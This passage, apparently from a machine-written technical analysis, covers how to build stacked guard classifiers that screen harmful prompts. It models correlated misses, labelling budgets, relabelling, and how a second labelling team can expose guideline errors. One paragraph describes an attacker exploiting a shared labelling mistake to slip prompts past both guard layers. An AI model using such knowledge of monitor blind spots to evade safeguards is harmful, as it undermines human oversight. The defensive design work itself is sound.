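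| Different tasks | 20,000, perhaps with new labels | Reliance on cues that only one task rewards | None | Weak, from one voting system that also varied other things |
| Disagreement penalty | 20,000 | Those due to chance in training | None | Fairly good, but unfavourable for large networks |

The fifth premise looks false if the data are split at random. A random split removes only the errors that come from which examples each layer happens to get, and a new seed accounts for more of the variation in neural networks' predictions than that selection does. Changing the backbone or the input can also reduce errors that a random split leaves, without taking labels away from any layer. None of these studies compared the methods in a stack under the OR rule at a fixed false-alarm rate, so the methods could rank differently for a particular pair of guard models. They can also be combined, for example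 by pairing a text classifier with a probe on a different backbone.

### Errors in the shared labels

One argument for separate data is that none of these methods changes the labels. If a disguised request for explosives is labelled harmless in the pool, a layer with a new seed or backbone still learns from that label. A disagreement penalty doesn't help either, because it measures each layer's error against the same wrong label. Examples planted in the pool also reach both layers.

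The GermEval system shows how easily the members of a varied ensemble can share a source of training data. Steigerwald and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 2,634 tweets to add examples of rare categories. The category for glorifying violence had 27 real examples and 81 synthetic ones. The winning ensembles mixed models, tasks or training methods, but their voters learned the rare categories largely from GPT-5.4's tweets. Steigerwald and colleagues acknowledge that these tweets may carry traces of the generator and that they didn't measure how varied the tweets were.

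Abe and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found some support for the reply. Methods for increasing diversity brought significant gains only in ensembles of small networks or when the members used other training data.

Sharing a labelled pool is less of a problem for missing topics than for wrong labels, because a second backbone may recognise a dangerous subject from pretraining even if the pool never mentions it. Layers that don't learn from the pool, such as HeteroGuard's prompted judges or hand-written rules, also aren't affected by its labelling mistakes or any planted examples.

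The reply supports only using a second source of data or labels. It doesn't support splitting the data into random halves, because the halves share most of these errors too.

Changing the seed, backbone or penalty helps less when more of the layers' shared misses come from the training data they have in common. Suppose two layers miss the same 64 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and 20 of those misses come from one labelling mistake. If a second backbone halves the other 44, the layers still share 42 misses, and further changes of seed, backbone or penalty are unlikely to bring the total below 20. An attacker who discovers the mistake can exploit it by sending only prompts of that kind, nearly all of which will get past both layers.

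## Dividing a fixed labelling budget

Labels from a second source can keep one team's mistakes from reaching every layer, but they cost money that could have enlarged a single pool. Suppose a developer can afford 40,000 labels to train two guard models. The developer could buy 40,000 labelled examples for both layers to share, or 20,000 for each layer from separate labelling programmes. The developer could also have two teams label the same 20,000 examples, or buy labels for a smaller number of examples that are hard for existing classifiers.

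### Fixed costs and the cost per label

A second labelling programme repeats setup costs as well as the labelling itself. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes a typical workflow. The project defines the task and writes guidelines, and annotators practise on trial tasks. Several annotators then answer each question, and a majority vote decides the label. Guidelines cost the same for 1,000 labels as for 20,000, and so does much of the training, while the cost of the answers grows with the dataset. For material about weapons, the developer may also need security clearance and secure storage for a second group of people.

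Quality control is also partly a fixed cost. Sreedhar and colleagues had a larger model write explanations for their training examples. They read 100 of the explanations by hand and found common faults, such as repetition and explicit mention of the correct label, then built automatic filters for the rest. A second dataset made in a different way would need its own inspection and filters.

Spending the same amount on set-up means giving up fewer labels when each label is expensive. At hypothetical prices of $0.50 per crowd label and $50 per expert label, $10,000 would buy 20,000 crowd labels but only 200 expert labels. However, an expert programme may cost much more to set up, because specialists are hard to recruit and vet.

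The best kind of label depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) assumed a price of $1 for a high-quality label and $0.10 for a weak one, and fine-tuned models on both kinds in turn. Averaged over five yes/no tasks, weak labels alone were best for budgets up to $64, a mixture was best between $256 and $1,024, and high-quality labels alone were best above that. Each model could learn from both kinds, so the experiment doesn't show whether one layer of a stack should get the weak labels and another the high-quality ones.

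### One shared pool compared with two separate ones

The learning curve and the joint miss formula together give a simple allocation model. Assume, as before, a floor of 4%, a miss rate of 10% at 20,000 examples and an exponent b of 0.3. A layer trained on n examples then has

miss rate = 4% + 6% × (20,000/n)^0.3

If both layers train on all 40,000 examples, each layer misses about 8.9% of harmful prompts. If their misses have a correlation (φ) of 0.60, 5.6% of harmful prompts get past both. If each layer instead trains on a separate set of 20,000 examples, each misses 10%. If separate data lowers φ to 0.50, 5.5% get past both. The developer would need hundreds of thousands of harmful test prompts to measure such a small difference.

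We change one or two assumptions at a time in the table. Using separate data reduces the amount of harmful content that gets through if its φ is below the break-even value in the last column. Unless a row lists other values, φ is 0.60 for the shared pool and 0.50 for separate data.

| Change to the assumptions | Misses per separate layer | Joint misses, shared pool | Joint misses, separate data | Break-even φ |
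|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 0.52 |
| b is 0.1 | 10.0% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 0.57 |
| b is 0.5 | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 0.47 |
| φ is 0.50 for the shared pool too | 10.0% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 0.43 |
| The budget is 4,000 labels | 16.0% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 0.48 |
| Setting up the second programme costs 5,000 labels | 10.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 0.50 |
| Setting it up costs 10,000 labels | 10.5% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 0.48 |
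| Three layers | 10.8% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 0.51 |
| Three layers, 5,000 labels to set up each extra programme | 11.4% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 0.49 |

(The three-layer figures also assume that difficulty follows a beta distribution across prompts, because φ alone doesn't determine how often three layers all miss.)

Fixed costs can easily determine whether separate data is better than a shared pool. If the second programme's set-up costs as much as 5,000 labels, an eighth of the budget, it cancels the whole advantage of separate data. A developer with money for only 4,000 labels couldn't afford that set-up, and would do slightly better with a shared pool even if the set-up were free.

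In the fourth row, a second backbone lowers φ to 0.50 without separate data. Separate data then has to lower φ to below 0.43. It might, since the layers with separate data can also have different backbones, but the developer should count only the reduction below 0.50 as a benefit of the second programme.

False alarms also weaken the case for separate data. Suppose each shared-pool layer blocks 1% of harmless prompts, and false alarms are as correlated between layers as misses are. Under the normal-curve assumption used earlier, the separate layers need higher thresholds for blocking to match the shared-pool stack's false-alarm rate. Their joint miss rate then rises from 5.5% to about 5.8%, and the break-even φ falls from 0.52 to about 0.48.

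The average F1 of NVIDIA's reasoning guards levelled off after about 5,000 examples. If misses do the same, doubling the shared pool barely reduces them, so spending that money on a second labelling programme instead loses almost no accuracy.

The developer could also spend that money on hard examples. In the model, enlarging the shared pool from 30,000 to 40,000 examples lowers each layer's miss rate by about 0.44 percentage points. If a hard example costs 2.5 times as much to find and label as an ordinary one, the developer could buy 4,000 hard examples for the price of those 10,000 ordinary ones. The hard examples are a better use of the money if they lower the miss rate by more than 0.44 points without making the layers' misses more correlated.

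### One good program or several

Software engineers have argued over the same choice in N-version programming, where several teams independently write a program to the same specification and the system compares or votes on their outputs. In 1997, Les Hatton argued that three programs of ordinary quality with a majority vote may be more reliable than one program that received all the effort, even though the three tend to fail together. He also argued that this advantage grows as the required reliability rises.

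Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, replied that this depends on how the overlap in failures changes as programs improve. In an experiment with 27 programs, the average single program failed 19 times as often as the average three-program system. Removing the worst programs, to imitate a better development process, first lowered this ratio to 7 and then raised it to 47 once nine were removed, which broadly supports Hatton.

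A second experiment, with 20 programs, had the opposite result. The ratio was 12 in a test condition where the average program failed on 2.9% of inputs, but only about 2 in a condition where it failed on 0.004%. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that the overlap can grow or shrink as programs improve, so using several programs is not always the more cost-effective choice.

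The allocation model has the same weakness, because it assumes that φ doesn't depend on the layers' accuracy. If doubling the shared pool makes the layers' remaining misses more alike and raises φ from 0.60 to 0.65, their joint miss rate is 6.0% instead of 5.6%, and separate data has a larger advantage. If doubling the pool instead lowers φ to 0.55, the joint miss rate is 5.2% and the shared pool is better.

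The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports that Lui Sha took the opposite position to Hatton in 2001. Sha compared spending a fixed amount of time and money on one program with splitting it across three, and almost always favoured the single program.

Diminishing returns are the main argument against putting all the effort into one program. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that testing tends to find the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing each one helps less. Doubling the effort on one program may therefore improve reliability less than adding a second program would. A learning curve flattens in much the same way. In the model, the first 20,000 labels bring a layer's miss rate down to 10%, and the next 20,000 lower it by only 1.1 points.

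A second program doesn't double every cost either. According to the same survey, each team must write its own code, but the project specifies the requirements only once, and comparing the programs' outputs can make testing cheaper. A developer could similarly save money by giving two labelling teams the same guidelines, but any mistake in those guidelines would then affect both datasets.

### New examples or second labels

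A second label can correct a careless mistake in the first. If three labellers are each right with probability p, independently of one another, their majority vote is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote of three labellers is right 78% of the time if each labeller is right 70% of the time, and 97% of the time if each is right 90% of the time. But if labelling is the only cost, buying three labels per example leaves the developer with a third as many examples.

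Labelling is rarely the only cost, and Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, included the cost of obtaining each unlabelled example:

total cost = cost per unlabelled example × examples + cost per label × labels

Suppose a label costs $1 and a prompt from a hired attacker costs $3. An example then costs $4 with one label and $8 with five, so collecting five labels per example halves the number of examples the budget covers. If prompts were free, it would cut the number to a fifth. Sheng and colleagues tested this 3:1 cost ratio on 12 datasets with simulated labellers who were right 60% of the time. A majority vote of five labels per example beat single labels on 11 datasets and tied on the other.

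When unlabelled examples were free, the better choice between relabelling old examples and labelling new ones depended on the labellers and on the data already collected. In one dataset, relabelling worked better with 100 examples and labellers who were right 60% of the time, while labelling new examples worked better with 50 examples and labellers who were right 80% of the time. Relabelling is more useful when labels are poor and the learning curve has already flattened.

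In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) studied problems with two classes and free unlabelled examples. By minimising an upper bound on the classifier's error, they calculated that one label per example is best if labellers are right at least 82.5% of the time and the dataset is large enough. In their experiments, single labels were best even when labellers were much less accurate.

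Their method trains a classifier, estimates each labeller's accuracy from how often that person disagrees with the classifier, and retrains with more weight on reliable labels. On photographs with real crowd labels, the method did best with one label for as many images as possible. In their simulations with an older method for estimating labellers' accuracy, however, five labels per example sometimes worked better than one.

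Safety labels may well be above the threshold. An independent annotator relabelled one of Yang's test sets and agreed with 86% of the original labels. If the labels were binary and both annotators were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would be right about 93% of the time. If they tend to make the same errors, their accuracy is lower.

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, compared two ways to use a budget of 12,000 labels for detecting offensive language, a task close to safety classification. They trained models on either 12,000 examples with one label each or 4,000 examples with three labels each. The average score over three models was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with triple labels. Single labels gave higher scores for every model and task they tested.

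Spreading the labels also worked better in a more recent simulation. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted how a whole panel of annotators would label each item in three datasets. Spreading a fixed budget over more items gave better predictions in all 15 comparisons, significantly so in 14. A second additional label on the same item improved predictions only about a third to two-fifths as much as the first. These results are about predicting annotators' votes, so they are only indirect evidence about training safety classifiers.

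The developer can also relabel only doubtful examples. Sheng and colleagues tested this with labellers who were right 60% of the time. Their best method chose examples whose existing labels conflicted and about which the trained models were unsure. Average accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when they spread the extra labels evenly over all the examples.

The benefit was much smaller in the test on offensive language. Chen, Yu and Bowman labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples it fitted worst. The average score was 81.6, compared with 81.5 for single labels. For the largest model, which most resembles a guard model's backbone, the score fell from 86.0 to 85.4.

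Other ways of choosing the examples might do better. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) stops buying labels for an example once confidence in the answer is high enough, which in simulations let the same budget cover roughly 23% to 50% more examples. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests looking for systematic patterns in how different kinds of annotators label different kinds of items, and spending more on the items where those patterns matter.

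If labelling mistakes are random, one label per example tends to work better when labellers are fairly accurate and unlabelled prompts are cheap, while several labels per example can work better when prompts are expensive or labels are poor. All this research concerns training one classifier at a time, usually on combined labels. If each layer of a stack learned from a different team's labels on the same 20,000 prompts, neither layer would benefit from a vote on the labels. In the allocation model, the disputed labels alone would then have to lower φ below 0.52, even before counting set-up costs.

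### How a second team can reveal systematic mistakes

Majority votes correct mistakes that different labellers make on different examples. Sheng and colleagues assume that a labeller is equally likely to be wrong about any example, and Khetan and colleagues assume that the chance of error depends only on the correct label. Neither assumption allows for a whole team mislabelling the same kind of prompt, although Sheng and colleagues expect real labellers' errors to be correlated.

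Suppose again that the guidelines tell labellers to mark a request as harmful only if it names a weapon, and that 2% of the examples are harmful requests that describe a weapon without naming it. A pool of 20,000 then contains about 400 of these wrong labels, and a pool of 40,000 about 800. The larger pool makes the mistaken rule easier to learn. More labels from the same team don't help, because everyone who follows the guidelines gives the same wrong answer.

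The usual checks don't reveal this mistake either. If the same team labelled the test set, the classifier and the test labels agree on these prompts, so the measured miss rate is lower than the true one. Khetan and colleagues' method would rate the labellers as accurate, since the classifier has learned their mistake and rarely disagrees with them.

A second team that writes its own guidelines from the developer's policy may not make this mistake. If it relabels 1,000 of the examples, and each team also makes random errors on 3%, the teams will disagree on about 76. Around 19 of these will be requests that describe a weapon without naming it. Someone who reads all 76 has a good chance of noticing the pattern. Comparing labels within the first team would not reveal it.

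This check costs far less than a second training set. Suppose setting up the second team costs as much as 5,000 labels and the team relabels 1,000 examples, leaving 34,000 labels for the shared pool. The joint miss rate then rises from 5.6% to 5.8%. If the check finds a mistake that had been letting 0.5% of all harmful prompts past both layers, fixing it could lower the rate to about 5.3%. In the model, two separate training sets with the same set-up cost give 5.6%. The check is worthwhile only if there is a serious mistake to find, which the developer can't know beforehand.

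Software experiments support the idea that shared instructions cause many of the mistakes that remain after checking. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes a project in which three teams wrote programs for a reactor protection system. In one part of the project, all the faults found by comparing the programs' outputs came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification. Five of these faults affected a single program, because the teams had read the specification differently, and two affected two programs.

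In another reactor experiment, the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults found overall, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of the specification faults. Collecting repeated labels from one team would probably also remove careless errors and leave those caused by the guidelines.

Two fully independent sets of guidelines may define harm differently. Bishop similarly warns that separate specifications may not be equivalent. Keeping teams apart can also prevent them from resolving ambiguities. According to the 2001 survey by Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against independently written software for its 777 aircraft partly because separation would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch errors in the requirements.

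The developer could have both teams separately label the same initial sample, compare their labels, and correct both sets of guidelines before buying the rest of the labels. This would reveal ambiguities while they are still cheap to fix. Each team should still collect its own prompts afterwards.

If the developer already has two separately labelled datasets, a similar check needs no second set of labels. A classifier trained on one dataset can score the other, and a reviewer can read the examples where it confidently disagrees with the label. Bishop reports that comparing independently written programs in this way found 31 of 33 known faults in one experiment. Some of the classifier's confident disagreements will be its own ordinary errors, so the reviewer would have more to read, and the check would miss any mistake that both labelling teams made.
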